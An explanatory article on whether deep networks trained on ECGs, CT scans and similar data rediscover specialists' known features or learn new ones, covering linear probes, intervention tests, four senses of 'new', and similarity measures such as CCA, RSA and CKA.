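# Do deep networks rediscover known features or learn new ones?

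## Known features and learned features

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gradually changes the weights until the network's output is close to the right answers on a large set of examples. Researchers now train such networks on raw data in cardiology, particle physics, genetics and chess. Specialists in these fields had long since identified and named the quantities they think matter, and worked out what they indicate. A trained network also contains quantities, which nobody chose. Some may be the specialists' own quantities in an unfamiliar form, while others may be new to the specialists, and it is difficult to tell the two kinds apart.

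Electrocardiograms are a good first case because doctors have studied them for more than a century and have an unusually full list of known features to compare with those a network learns.

### What cardiologists measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Every normal beat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the signal spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that follows as the ventricles, the lower chambers, activate. Its tall upward point is the R peak. The T wave is broader and smoother, and marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Cardiologists also measure the intervals between these features. The RR interval, from one R peak to the next, gives the heart rate, and *ECG-LDC* (2026) puts its normal range at 0.6 to 1 second, or 60 to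 100 beats a minute. *ECG for laboratory values* (2026) defines the QT interval as covering both the activation and recovery of the ventricles.

The letters come from the Dutch physiologist Willem Einthoven. AlGhatrif and Lindsay (2012), in *A brief review*, recount that Einthoven first labelled the five deflections A to E, then corrected the curve mathematically for the instrument's inertia and labelled the corrected curve P to T. In 1901 he built a far more sensitive recorder. In 1909 Thomas Lewis used the ECG to show that a familiar kind of irregular heartbeat came from atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. Physicians later noticed that the early three-lead recordings (a lead is one electrical view of the heart) could miss heart attacks in some areas, so they added more leads. In 1954 the American Heart Association published its standard for the twelve leads used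 today.

A domain feature is a quantity that specialists in a field have defined and already measure. Often they also know the mechanism behind it. In atrial fibrillation, disorganised impulses overwhelm the regular ones that start each beat, so the P waves disappear and the R peaks arrive at irregular times. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020) describes features like these as the product of decades of research. They also have exact definitions. For example, one measure of irregularity is the fraction of successive pairs of RR intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. If four intervals in a row last 800, 810, 880 and 790 milliseconds, the changes are 10, 70 and 90 milliseconds, so the feature equals two thirds.

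Software now does most of the measuring. *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (Attia, Lerman and Friedman, 2021) relied on a commercial system that finds each QRS complex, aligns the beats and averages them into one representative beat. The system then locates where each wave starts and stops and records heights, widths, areas and slopes. People still check such measurements when precision matters. For *Physiologic heart rate dependency of the PQ interval and its sex differences*, at least two cardiologists independently corrected the computer's marks and also judged whether each point could be located with enough certainty.

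This procedure discards much of the recording. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 numbers, while Attia, Lerman and Friedman's list has 245 domain features. Averaging the beats also erases most differences between one beat and the next. *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* adds that a change in the heart must be substantial before it alters a named feature enough to support a diagnosis, while a network can pick up many small changes that vary together. A network could therefore learn features beyond the list, but this does not show that they would be useful.

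### What a network builds from the raw signal

The networks that Attia, Lerman and Friedman examined came from an earlier project at the Mayo Clinic. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used recordings from 499,727 patients to develop one network that estimates a patient's age and another that identifies a patient's sex. They supplied only the raw signal and the patient's age or sex, with no description of known ECG features such as the P wave.

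Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the signal. At each position a filter multiplies a short stretch of voltages by its weights and adds up the results, so it responds strongly to one shape and weakly to others. The sums pass through a simple nonlinear function and then to the next set of filters, which respond to patterns in the first set's output. Each such stage is a layer. Later layers combine the twelve leads, and the last convolutional layer reduces the whole recording to 640 numbers. A final group of layers turns those numbers into an age or a probability that the patient is male. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the filters come to respond to whatever shapes help reduce the error.

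A network's learned representation of an input is the list of numbers that an internal layer computes for that input. The 640 numbers for an ECG can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 640 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed list of 640 weights, one per coordinate, and a recording's position along the direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. Researchers look at directions because a single coordinate may respond to several unrelated things, whereas a weighted sum of many coordinates can sometimes isolate one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

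R-squared (R²), a common measure of success in this subject, is the share of the variation in a quantity that a model's predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everybody. The age network had an R² of 0.7 on 275,056 new patients, so its squared errors totalled about 30 per cent of what they would have been if it had predicted the average age every time.

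The usual measure for yes-or-no tasks is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network that predicted sex from ECGs had an AUC of 0.968, so for a randomly chosen man and woman, it would give the man the higher "male" score about 97% of the time.

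The 2019 study also tested five domain features one at a time on the sex task. The best, the duration of the QRS complex, reached an AUC of only 0.683. The network could have outperformed it by combining hundreds of weak known features, so comparing the network with single features cannot show that it found something new.

### Reading a known feature from a layer

To find out whether a layer contains a domain feature, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the learned representation. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It computes

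estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the h's are the layer's numbers, the w's are weights (together, a direction) and b is a constant. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 2, 0.5 and 1, and a probe for the RR interval had weights 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1 with a constant of 0.4. The estimate would be 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.9 seconds. The researcher fits the weights on one set of recordings and scores the probe on another, and the network itself stays fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without disturbing what they measure.

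Alain and Bengio also point out that no layer can add information that was absent from the input. But how easily a simple model can extract that information changes from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, linear probes for the content of a picture were wrong 94 per cent of the time after the first block of layers and 31 per cent of the time after the last, although the later layers cannot have had more information. Likewise, everything in a learned representation of an ECG was already in the voltages, as was every domain feature, so a learned feature can only be new relative to what people had already extracted.

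A linear probe is deliberately weak. Finding R peaks and timing the gaps between them requires nonlinear computation, so if a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover the RR interval, earlier layers must have done most of that computation. A more powerful probe might do the computation itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Even a linear probe needs a baseline, because Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. A good score on a trained network is therefore stronger evidence that training produced the feature when the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy.

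### Encoded versus used

A successful probe shows that a layer encodes a feature, meaning that the feature can be computed from the layer's activations. The network uses the feature only if its output depends on it. A layer can easily encode a feature that the network doesn't use.

Of the domain features that Attia and colleagues tried to read from the age network in 2021, the average RR interval came out best, with an R² of 0.835, even though heart rate and age were almost unrelated among their patients (R² 0.0009). The researchers took this as a sign that some learned features belong to ECGs in general rather than to the specific task, which seems reasonable. They also wrote that the age and sex networks "seem to utilize the same human-selected features", but a linear probe cannot show that a network uses a feature. Nor does the missing correlation show that the age network ignores heart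 rate. The QT interval changes with heart rate, so cardiologists routinely correct QT measurements for heart rate, and a network could be making a similar correction when it estimates age.

Probes can find features that did not help a network with its training task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments on language networks in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes sometimes learned to predict the property anyway.

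To test for use, one has to intervene. A common method removes from the layer's numbers h whatever lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. After this step the probe gives the same reading for every input, and the researcher runs the rest of the network on h′. If performance drops, the network was probably using what the step removed, though the removal may have damaged other information too. If performance holds up, little follows, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

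Recent work on language models suggests how large the gap can be between what a probe reads and what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a probe for true and false statements into smaller component features. Removing the components that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for random ones. The fitting method also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes read their targets well along directions that failed the intervention test, and in a toy transformer (a small version of the design behind language models) even exhaustive data did not fix this. Attia, Lerman and Friedman also fitted their probes by ordinary least squares. Nobody has shown that ECG networks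 have the same problem, but it is a reason not to assume that the direction that best reads the RR interval is the one the age network uses.

### Two verdicts on the heartbeat

If networks find features that specialists don't know about, specialists could learn from them. A *Nature* paper of June 2026 by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues gives a striking example from cardiology. According to Scientific American, the team trained a standard 64-layer network on more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs matched to death certificates, and the network identified about 2.2 per cent of patients as at high risk of sudden cardiac death. Cardiologists had never found a pattern that reliably identified such patients. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the visible pattern behind the prediction includes a tilt in the heart's overall electrical axis, which cardiologists have long measured, and a slurring at the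 end of the R wave in one lead, which nobody had described before. The finding is not yet a basis for changing treatment.

Specialists cannot always see the features a network uses. In *Prediction of mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, a network predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 from ECGs that physicians had read as normal, and in a blinded survey cardiologists could not see many of the predictive features. A doctor who cannot see these features has no independent way to check the prediction for a given patient. A feature that no expert recognises may also reflect a pattern in how one hospital collected its recordings rather than anything in the heart.

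Two early studies reached different conclusions about whether ECG networks go beyond the known features. Beer and colleagues concluded in 2020 that networks detecting atrial fibrillation mostly rediscover the P wave and the rhythm of the R peaks. In 2021, Attia and colleagues concluded that the age and sex networks rely largely on features people would recognise but also use novel ones, which help to explain their superior performance. The second conclusion is less secure, because Attia and colleagues list false associations and loosely defined domain features as other possible reasons why the known features did not account for everything.

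Both answers could be right, depending on what the network is trained to predict. Cardiologists recognise atrial fibrillation on an ECG by its missing P waves and irregular R peaks, so a network trained to reproduce their diagnosis would gain little from learning a third sign. But cardiologists cannot reliably read age or sex from an ECG, and the labels for these do not depend on their readings, so a network trained to predict them could learn features that cardiologists do not use.

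## Four meanings of "new"

Whether a network trained on heartbeat recordings has learned anything new also depends on what "new" means. The network could detect something in the voltages that the standard measurements don't capture, or it could combine standard measurements in a formula nobody had tried. It could also use a measurement that doctors routinely take without knowing it matters for the disease in question. Evidence that a network has done one of these things often doesn't show that it has done another.

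The target is whatever the network predicts, and the known set is the list of domain features with which a study compares the network. "New" then has at least four senses:

| Sense | What the claim means | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The feature helps to predict the target in a way that nothing computed from the known set can | The known set and the target |
| New combination | The feature is a function of the known set that nobody had written down or used | The known set, the functions people already had, and the date |
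| New use | Specialists already measured the quantity but did not know that it mattered for this task | The task and the date |
| New to people | No expert recognises or applies the pattern | Which experts, and the date |

A feature cannot be both new information and a new combination relative to the same set of known features, because anything computed from those features contains no information beyond them. A feature of either kind can also be new in either of the other two senses.

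### New information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and someone who already knows the result has none. New information has an exact definition in these terms, called conditional mutual information:

I(Z;Y|F) = H(Y|F) − H(Y|F,Z)

Y is the target, such as whether a patient dies within a year. F is the patient's values on every feature in the known set, and Z is the learned representation. The vertical bar means "given". H(Y|F) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once F is known, and H(Y|F,Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known too. The network has new information if the difference between them, I(Z;Y|F), is greater than 0.

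Suppose that half of the patients with any given set of known values die within a year, so F leaves one bit of uncertainty. If a learned feature splits these patients into two equal groups, with risks of 10 and 90 per cent, the uncertainty within each group is about 0.47 bits. The feature therefore adds about 0.53 bits of new information.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use the same quantity to compare two learned representations, which they call equivalent for a task only if neither adds anything to the other. Novelty requires only that the network add something to the known features, so that I(Z;Y|F) is above zero. The reverse quantity, I(F;Y|Z), measures what specialists know and the network missed, and it can be large at the same time. A network that predicts worse than the known set may therefore still have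 new information.

The answer depends heavily on F. If F contained every voltage in an ECG, I(Z;Y|F) would be zero for every network, and everything a network learned would count as a rephrasing. It could be positive if F contained only the standard measurements.

### Two coins

Toss two fair coins, a and b, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The target y is 1 if the coins differ:

| a | b | y |
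|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either coin alone gives 0 bits about y, because the other coin is still equally likely to match it or not. Together, a and b determine y and give 1 bit. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, call this synergy, to distinguish it from information that only one source provides and information that both sources each provide. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats the coin rule, called exclusive-or, as the standard example.

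Now suppose that one unit in a network computes y. The unit adds no information to the known set {a, b}, because the two coins already determine y. Yet no linear formula w₁a + w₂b + c can compute y. The formula's predictions for the two rows where the coins differ add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its predictions for the two rows where they match. The correct answers add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The linear formula with the smallest squared error predicts 0.5 every time, which gives an R² of 0. Adding a cut-off does not help, because two scores above the cut-off cannot have the same sum as two scores below it.

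If the formula may also use the product of the coins, it can be a + b − 2ab, which equals y in every row. So whether the unit goes beyond the known features depends on which functions of them a study allows. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced usable information, which accounts for this by counting only what a stated class of models can extract.

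The unit therefore fails the test for new information. It would be a new combination if nobody had written the rule down, but exclusive-or is in textbooks on digital circuits. It could also reveal a new use for the coins, since specialists who tested them one at a time would have dismissed both as irrelevant to y. Whether the rule is new to people depends on whether experts already compare the coins when they guess, which is not a mathematical question.

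Adding features to the known set can increase or decrease the new information a learned feature supplies. If the set contains only a, the unit supplies one full bit. Coin b supplies nothing when the set is empty and one bit once the set contains a. Researchers who test a learned feature only by itself can miss this dependence on the known set.

### Old measurements in new roles

Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. If weight and height are both in the known set, BMI adds no information about any target. If only weight is in the set, BMI can add information because it also depends on height. For example, a person who weighs 80 kilograms has a BMI of about 31 if they are 1.60 metres tall and about 22 if they are 1.90 metres tall.

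BMI is a combination of weight and height, and it is much older than its name. Heymsfield, Sorkin and colleagues (2024), in *Weight/height2*, trace it to a footnote in an 1835 book by Adolphe Quetelet, who compared 12 short and 12 tall adults of each sex and found that weight rose roughly with the square of height. Later researchers tried the ratio as a measure of body build and fatness. In 1972 Ancel Keys and colleagues compared it with rival indices and gave it its present name. A network that arrived at the ratio in 1971 would have rediscovered something well over a century old, though a search for "body mass index" would probably not have found it.

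The choice of allowed functions matters here too. BMI is not a weighted sum of weight and height, but its logarithm is a weighted sum of their logarithms (log weight minus twice log height). A study that gave a linear model only the raw measurements might conclude that BMI was a new feature, even though the model could have expressed it on a log scale if given the logarithms.

Red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size, is a clearer case of new use. Laboratories compute it as part of a complete blood count, and doctors had long used it to classify anaemias. Felker and colleagues, in *Red cell distribution width as a novel prognostic marker in heart failure* (2007), searched the routine laboratory results of 2,679 patients with chronic heart failure for signs of risk. According to Xanthopoulos, Giamouzis and colleagues, in *Red Blood Cell Distribution Width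 in Heart Failure* (2022), it was the most strongly associated of 36 laboratory values with cardiovascular death or admission to hospital for heart failure, and the risk was 17 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase. A later analysis of 28 studies and 102,689 participants also linked higher values to higher mortality, though the exact mechanism is still unknown.

Whether red cell distribution width was also new information depends on the known set. If the set contains every routine blood value, the width was not new, because it is already on the list. If the set contains only the markers that cardiologists used for heart failure at the time, the width was probably new. Several later studies found that it improved predictions even when doctors already had the natriuretic peptides, hormones that a strained heart releases. Both known sets are reasonable, so a study has to state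 which one it uses. The same choice arises with DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease. Claims of new use also go out of date. Some risk scores for heart failure now include red cell distribution width, so a network that picked it up today would be rediscovering it.

### Patterns experts use without naming

Professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour by sex, with over 98 per cent accuracy. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

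Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked a sexer who had examined 55 million chicks over 50 years to circle the critical area in 18 pictures. Each area contained a tiny bump, convex in males and flat or concave in females. The researchers then wrote an instruction sheet that took novices about a minute to read. Novices who read it improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct on the pictures, while those who didn't read it did not improve. Five professionals averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures, many of which showed rare and difficult types. The instructions also made the novices' mistakes more like the professionals', and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is good evidence that the professionals had been relying largely on the shape of the bump.

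If a network learned to use that shape, the shape might add information beyond a list of features from a training manual, since none of the sexers interviewed remembered seeing such diagrams in training. But it would not be new to people, because the sexers used it all day.

Medicine has similar gaps between what experts write down and what they do. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes how nurses in newborn intensive care spot the start of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Each early sign is likely to appear at some point in any infant's stay, so experienced nurses watch for clusters of subtle signs over time. New nurses could learn little of this from the instructional literature. If a network learned the same clusters, they would seem new to a researcher who took the known features from textbooks, even though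 experienced nurses already use them.

### One study, several answers

A medical study's claim to have found new features can be true in one sense of "new" and false in another. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with networks trained on abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They split the learned representations into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a list in which only a few entries are active at once. An AI agent searched the medical literature and assembled 411 published markers for 21 future diagnoses. These markers alone predicted the diagnoses with an average AUC of 0.749 in patients whose data were not used to fit the models. Adding ten learned features per diagnosis raised the AUC to 0.774.

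This is decent evidence that the learned features contain information the 411 markers lack. It is not conclusive, because the markers-only model may not have extracted everything the markers contain, in which case part of the gain came from combining them better. The result also varies with the target. For dementia, the AUC went from 0.871 to 0.870, so the learned features added nothing detectable.

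For one form of heart failure, the AUC rose from 0.824 to 0.854. The learned features included an enlarged spleen, low blood-cell counts and raised nitrogen waste in the blood, which doctors already measure but which were not on the list of published markers for that diagnosis. It is fair to call these features new information relative to the list, and perhaps a new use of known signs, but not signs unknown to doctors.

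Another learned feature helped to predict sepsis. Radiologists had not consistently mentioned the pattern in their reports, but visual review of the scans identified it as severely distended, fluid-filled bowel, and earlier research had already linked bowel obstruction to sepsis. A pattern around the liver and bile ducts, which the team labelled I87, is more likely to be new to people. It was associated with 96 of 141 later diagnoses, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment for other factors. Previous gallbladder removal and known liver conditions only partly explained the pattern. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be an unrecognised sign of disease. This is possible, but some radiologists might recognise it even though the team found no existing label for it.

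### What each claim would need

To show that learned features carry new information, researchers need to fix the set of known features in advance and give it to a model flexible enough to find complicated combinations. Adding the learned features must then still improve predictions on new cases. The two-coin example shows why a linear model is not enough.

Showing that a learned feature is a new combination requires a formula that reproduces it from the known set and a search for earlier versions of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model had access to, since an idea can be unfamiliar to an evaluator without being new. Such searches are hard to do well. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reworded 95 published papers into 380 proposals that looked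 new. The automated checks that rejected the largest number of unoriginal proposals also rejected the most ideas that human researchers later carried out. In their own method, the researchers judge each claim in a proposal separately. This would also suit learned features, because a finding such as "Spleen size predicts this form of heart failure" combines an old measurement with a link that may be new.

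Establishing a new use requires a search for papers that link the quantity to the outcome, because many papers will cover the quantity alone. The link also has to hold in other groups of patients, as it did for red cell distribution width.

The best way to find out whether a pattern is new to people is to test practising experts. Asking them is not enough, because experts can use a pattern without being able to describe it, as chick sexers do. Researchers could give them pairs of cases that match on every known feature but differ in the one the network learned. If the experts reliably judge the two cases differently, they are already responding to the pattern or to something closely tied to it.

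## Comparing learned features with known ones

Before testing a learned feature on experts, researchers can calculate how the whole learned representation compares with the known features. They run the same recordings through the network and through ordinary measuring software, which produces two tables with one row per recording. Table X has the network's numbers as its columns, and table Y has the known features. For the Mayo Clinic networks that estimate age and sex from ECGs, X has 640 columns and Y has 245.

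The columns of learned features aren't paired with the columns of known ones. A network may spread heart rate over dozens of its 640 numbers, in no recognisable unit, so comparing single columns would often miss it. Canonical correlation analysis, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment avoid this problem in different ways. Their formulas below assume that every column has a mean of zero, so the researcher first subtracts each column's mean.

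### Three measures of similarity

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the learned features and a weighted sum of the known features that correlate with each other as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

Here a and b are lists of weights, and the maximum is over all choices of them. This maximum, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. The procedure then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and repeats this until it has one pair for each column of the smaller table. Comparing 640 columns with 245 therefore gives 245 canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1. Researchers often average them, or their squares, to get a single score.

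Suppose one of a layer's numbers equals three times the QT interval minus the RR interval. Neither interval alone matches it perfectly, but CCA would give the weights 3 and −1 and a correlation of 1. The score also stays the same if the columns of either table are rescaled or mixed in any way that a linear formula could reverse. A good argument for this is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it could undo the mixing and leave the network's output unchanged.

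Matching known features to weighted sums of learned ones is unreliable when there are few recordings. With 100 recordings and 100 linearly independent learned features, a weighted sum of the learned features can reproduce any list of 100 numbers exactly, so every known feature seems to be present. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that when there are as many linearly independent features as recordings, any measure that, like CCA, is unaffected by linear mixing of the features gives the same score whatever the features' values.

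Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, people and even species. Two brains have no columns in common, so the method compares relations between inputs instead. For each table, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of rows, then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j)), over all pairs of recordings i and j

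If three patients have heart rates of 60, 62 and 100, the distances between them are 2, 40 and 38. A layer that places the same patients at distances of 1, 20 and 19 gets a score of 1, even if none of its numbers looks like a heart rate. With straight-line distances, rotating a table, shifting it or multiplying all of it by a constant does not change the score. Rotation mixes the columns but preserves every distance.

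Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The table YᵀX contains, up to a constant, the covariance of every known feature with every learned one. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the numerator measures how strongly the known and learned features vary together overall. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing recordings pair by pair gives the same number if the inner product is used to measure how alike two recordings are. According to *System identification of neural systems* (2023), linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions.

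CKA differs from CCA mainly in how it treats variance. Any table can be rewritten in terms of its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions sorted by how much the recordings vary along them. In those terms,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

where u and v are the components of the two tables, each scaled to length 1, and λ and μ are their variances. CCA adds up the same squared overlaps without the variances. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore counts equally in CCA and hardly at all in CKA.

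| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | The best-matching weighted sums of columns | Any reversible linear mixing or stretching of the columns |
| RSA, with straight-line distances | Distances between pairs of recordings | Rotation, shifting, and scaling the whole table |
| Linear CKA | Covariances between columns, which favours directions with high variance | Rotation, shifting, and scaling the whole table |

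Kornblith and colleagues tested measures of layer similarity on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was in the same position. It was 99.3 per cent of the time when they used CKA, compared with 1.4 and 10.6 per cent for two versions of CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well. These results are a fair reason for CKA's popularity, but a measure can do well on this test by detecting what networks have in common, while finding new features requires a measure that responds to small differences.

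### How much of two ECG networks the known features explain

Attia and colleagues made the most direct comparison for ECGs in their 2021 study. They took 100,000 Mayo Clinic recordings from 1994 to 2017, none of which had been used to build the networks, and computed both tables for all of them. Then they trained student models to reproduce a network's output from the 245 domain features alone. One student was a weighted sum of these features, and the other was a small neural network with layers of 128 and 64 units. They fitted the students on half of the recordings and tested them on the other half.

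| | Age network | Sex network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear student, R² | 0.571 | 0.494 |
| Nonlinear student, R² | 0.702 | 0.685 |
| Canonical correlations of at least 0.85 (out of 245) | 13 | 15 |
| Canonical correlations of at least 0.90 | 8 | 10 |
| Probe for average RR interval, R² | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Probe for PR interval, R² | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| Probe for T-wave duration, R² (best lead) | 0.248 | 0.255 |

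The paper's discussion swaps two of these figures, giving 70.2 per cent for sex and 68.5 per cent for age. The results section shows that 70.2 per cent is the figure for age, because it reports the age network's gain from the nonlinear student as 13.1 points, which is 70.2 minus 57.1.

Attia and colleagues take the gap between the two students as evidence that the networks use known features in nonlinear ways. This is plausible for age. For sex, part of the gap probably arises because the network outputs a probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1. A weighted sum can't reproduce that flattening, no matter how well it captures the underlying features.

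Only 13 of the 245 correlations were strong, though Attia and colleagues note that the domain features overlap heavily, since 14 principal components contain 90 per cent of their variance. This overlap makes 13 look better, but the two counts measure different things. CCA disregards variance, so the 13 matched directions need not correspond to the 14 principal components, and could include minor combinations of measurements while a major one goes unmatched. Chance would not explain the strong correlations, because with 50,000 test recordings, two unrelated sets of features of this size would have a top canonical correlation of only about 0.18.

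The probes predicted largely the same features best in both networks, including heart rate, which is almost unrelated to age. Attia and colleagues suggest that the worst-predicted features didn't help with the networks' tasks, so the networks didn't learn them. This explanation doesn't fit the PR interval well, because that interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, tends to lengthen with age. The network may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Alternatively, the software may measure it badly, since the start of a P wave is often hard to locate, and no probe can predict measurement error.

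Attia and colleagues offer three explanations for the 30 per cent of the age network's output that even the nonlinear student missed. The network may have found components of the signal that most people have not defined, including the "gestalt" that experienced physicians respond to but cannot put into words. The definitions of the known features may be too loose or ambiguous to classify patients reliably. Or the network may have learned false associations that held only in the training data. They nevertheless favour the first explanation in their conclusion.

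The study doesn't establish this, for two reasons beyond those its authors list. The 245 measurements describe one averaged beat, so a student would probably fail to reproduce the output of a network that detected an irregular rhythm, even though irregularity is a long-established domain feature. The student was also small. Moving from a weighted sum to two modest layers raised R² for age by 0.13, and a larger model with more data might have raised it further.

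The biggest problem is that the students predicted the network's output, not the patients' ages, so some of the unexplained 30 per cent may be the network's mistakes. The paper does not test whether the unexplained part of the output tracks true age, which would be needed to show that unlisted features improve performance. There is good evidence that known features can reproduce most of these networks' output, but the evidence for new features is suggestive at best.

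### ECG comparisons before and since

A forerunner of the Mayo study used much cruder domain features. Ferretti, Barbiero and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Uncovering Feature Extraction from Temporal Signals in Deep CNN*, trained a ten-layer network to classify heartbeats from 48 patients. They then correlated its filters' outputs with 15 hand-made statistics of the signal, such as its mean, maximum and root mean square (a measure of overall size). The strongest correlations, about 0.88 in absolute value, were all in the first layer. They conclude that the network extracted features like the hand-made ones in its early layers and more abstract ones in its later layers. But almost any filter that slides over a signal will respond more when the signal is bigger, so without an untrained network for comparison, a correlation with overall size is weak evidence that training produced the correlation.

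More recent ECG studies have used only parts of the Mayo method. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, on detecting weak pumping in patients with a conduction fault, correlates a network's scores with eight standard measurements one at a time. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* describes a linear student model for a network that predicts leaking valves. The student's inputs are learned descriptions of the beat, so its performance does not directly show how much the known features explain.

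*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a follow-up on age and sex. The team trained variational autoencoders on 1,169,387 ECGs. These networks compress each averaged beat into a list of factors and rebuild the beat from them. The team then predicted age from the factors. When the autoencoder kept more detail, with 51 informative factors instead of 18, the average error of a nonlinear model fell from 9.71 to 8.52 years. A linear model improved less, from 10.85 to 10.07 years.

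Fine details of the beat's shape carry information about age, and a coarse list of measurements could well miss some of it. Nonlinear combinations of factors also matter, even when the factors are easy to interpret. Both points apply to the Mayo result. But when Patlatzoglou and colleagues traced how the typical beat changes with age, they mostly found textbook signs: a leftward tilt of the electrical axis, longer PR, QRS and QT intervals, and a smaller QRS complex. This looks more like rediscovering known features than finding new ones, although the factors are learned and the experiment can't show how much the Mayo list of 245 would have captured.

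*CADENCE* (2026) compares individual learned features with known ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split one layer of a general-purpose ECG network into 8,192 units, each of which can be matched against clinical labels and wave shapes. The best unit for each clinical label had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the layer's original coordinates. For wave shapes, the figures were 0.90 and 0.83. Some of this improvement may come from choosing among 8,192 units rather than the layer's smaller number of coordinates. Switching off units associated with particular labels selectively changed the output of models built on the network, which is better evidence that the models use those units than a match alone. Matching can still identify only units that correspond to something known.

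### Why a high score leaves room for something new

Imagine a layer with two uncorrelated directions. One is heart rate, with a variance of 99. The other has a variance of 1 and is a pattern nobody has ever measured, and this pattern alone determines the label that the network predicts. If the known set contains only heart rate, then

CKA = 99² / (√(99² + 1²) × 99) ≈ 0.9999

By this measure, the layer almost perfectly matches the known set. But heart rate doesn't help predict the label, and everything in the layer that does is new information. CCA does no better, because a known set with one column yields only one canonical correlation, which here equals 1.

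The network can still use the new direction despite its small variance, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. If the researcher had first rescaled both directions to a variance of 1, CKA would be about 0.71, although the layer would contain the same information.

A layer can have a similarity score of 0.9999 even when its whole value lies in something new. A low score can mislead in the opposite direction. In the two-coin example, CCA and linear CKA between the coins and the unit that compares them are both zero, even though the unit adds no information beyond the coins.

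Real networks resemble the first example but are less extreme. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks trained from different starting weights, they found the similarity mainly in the directions with the largest variance. In a 64-unit layer near the output, the networks shared only about ten directions, roughly one for each of the ten kinds of picture in the data. The remaining directions barely affect the similarity score, whatever they contain.

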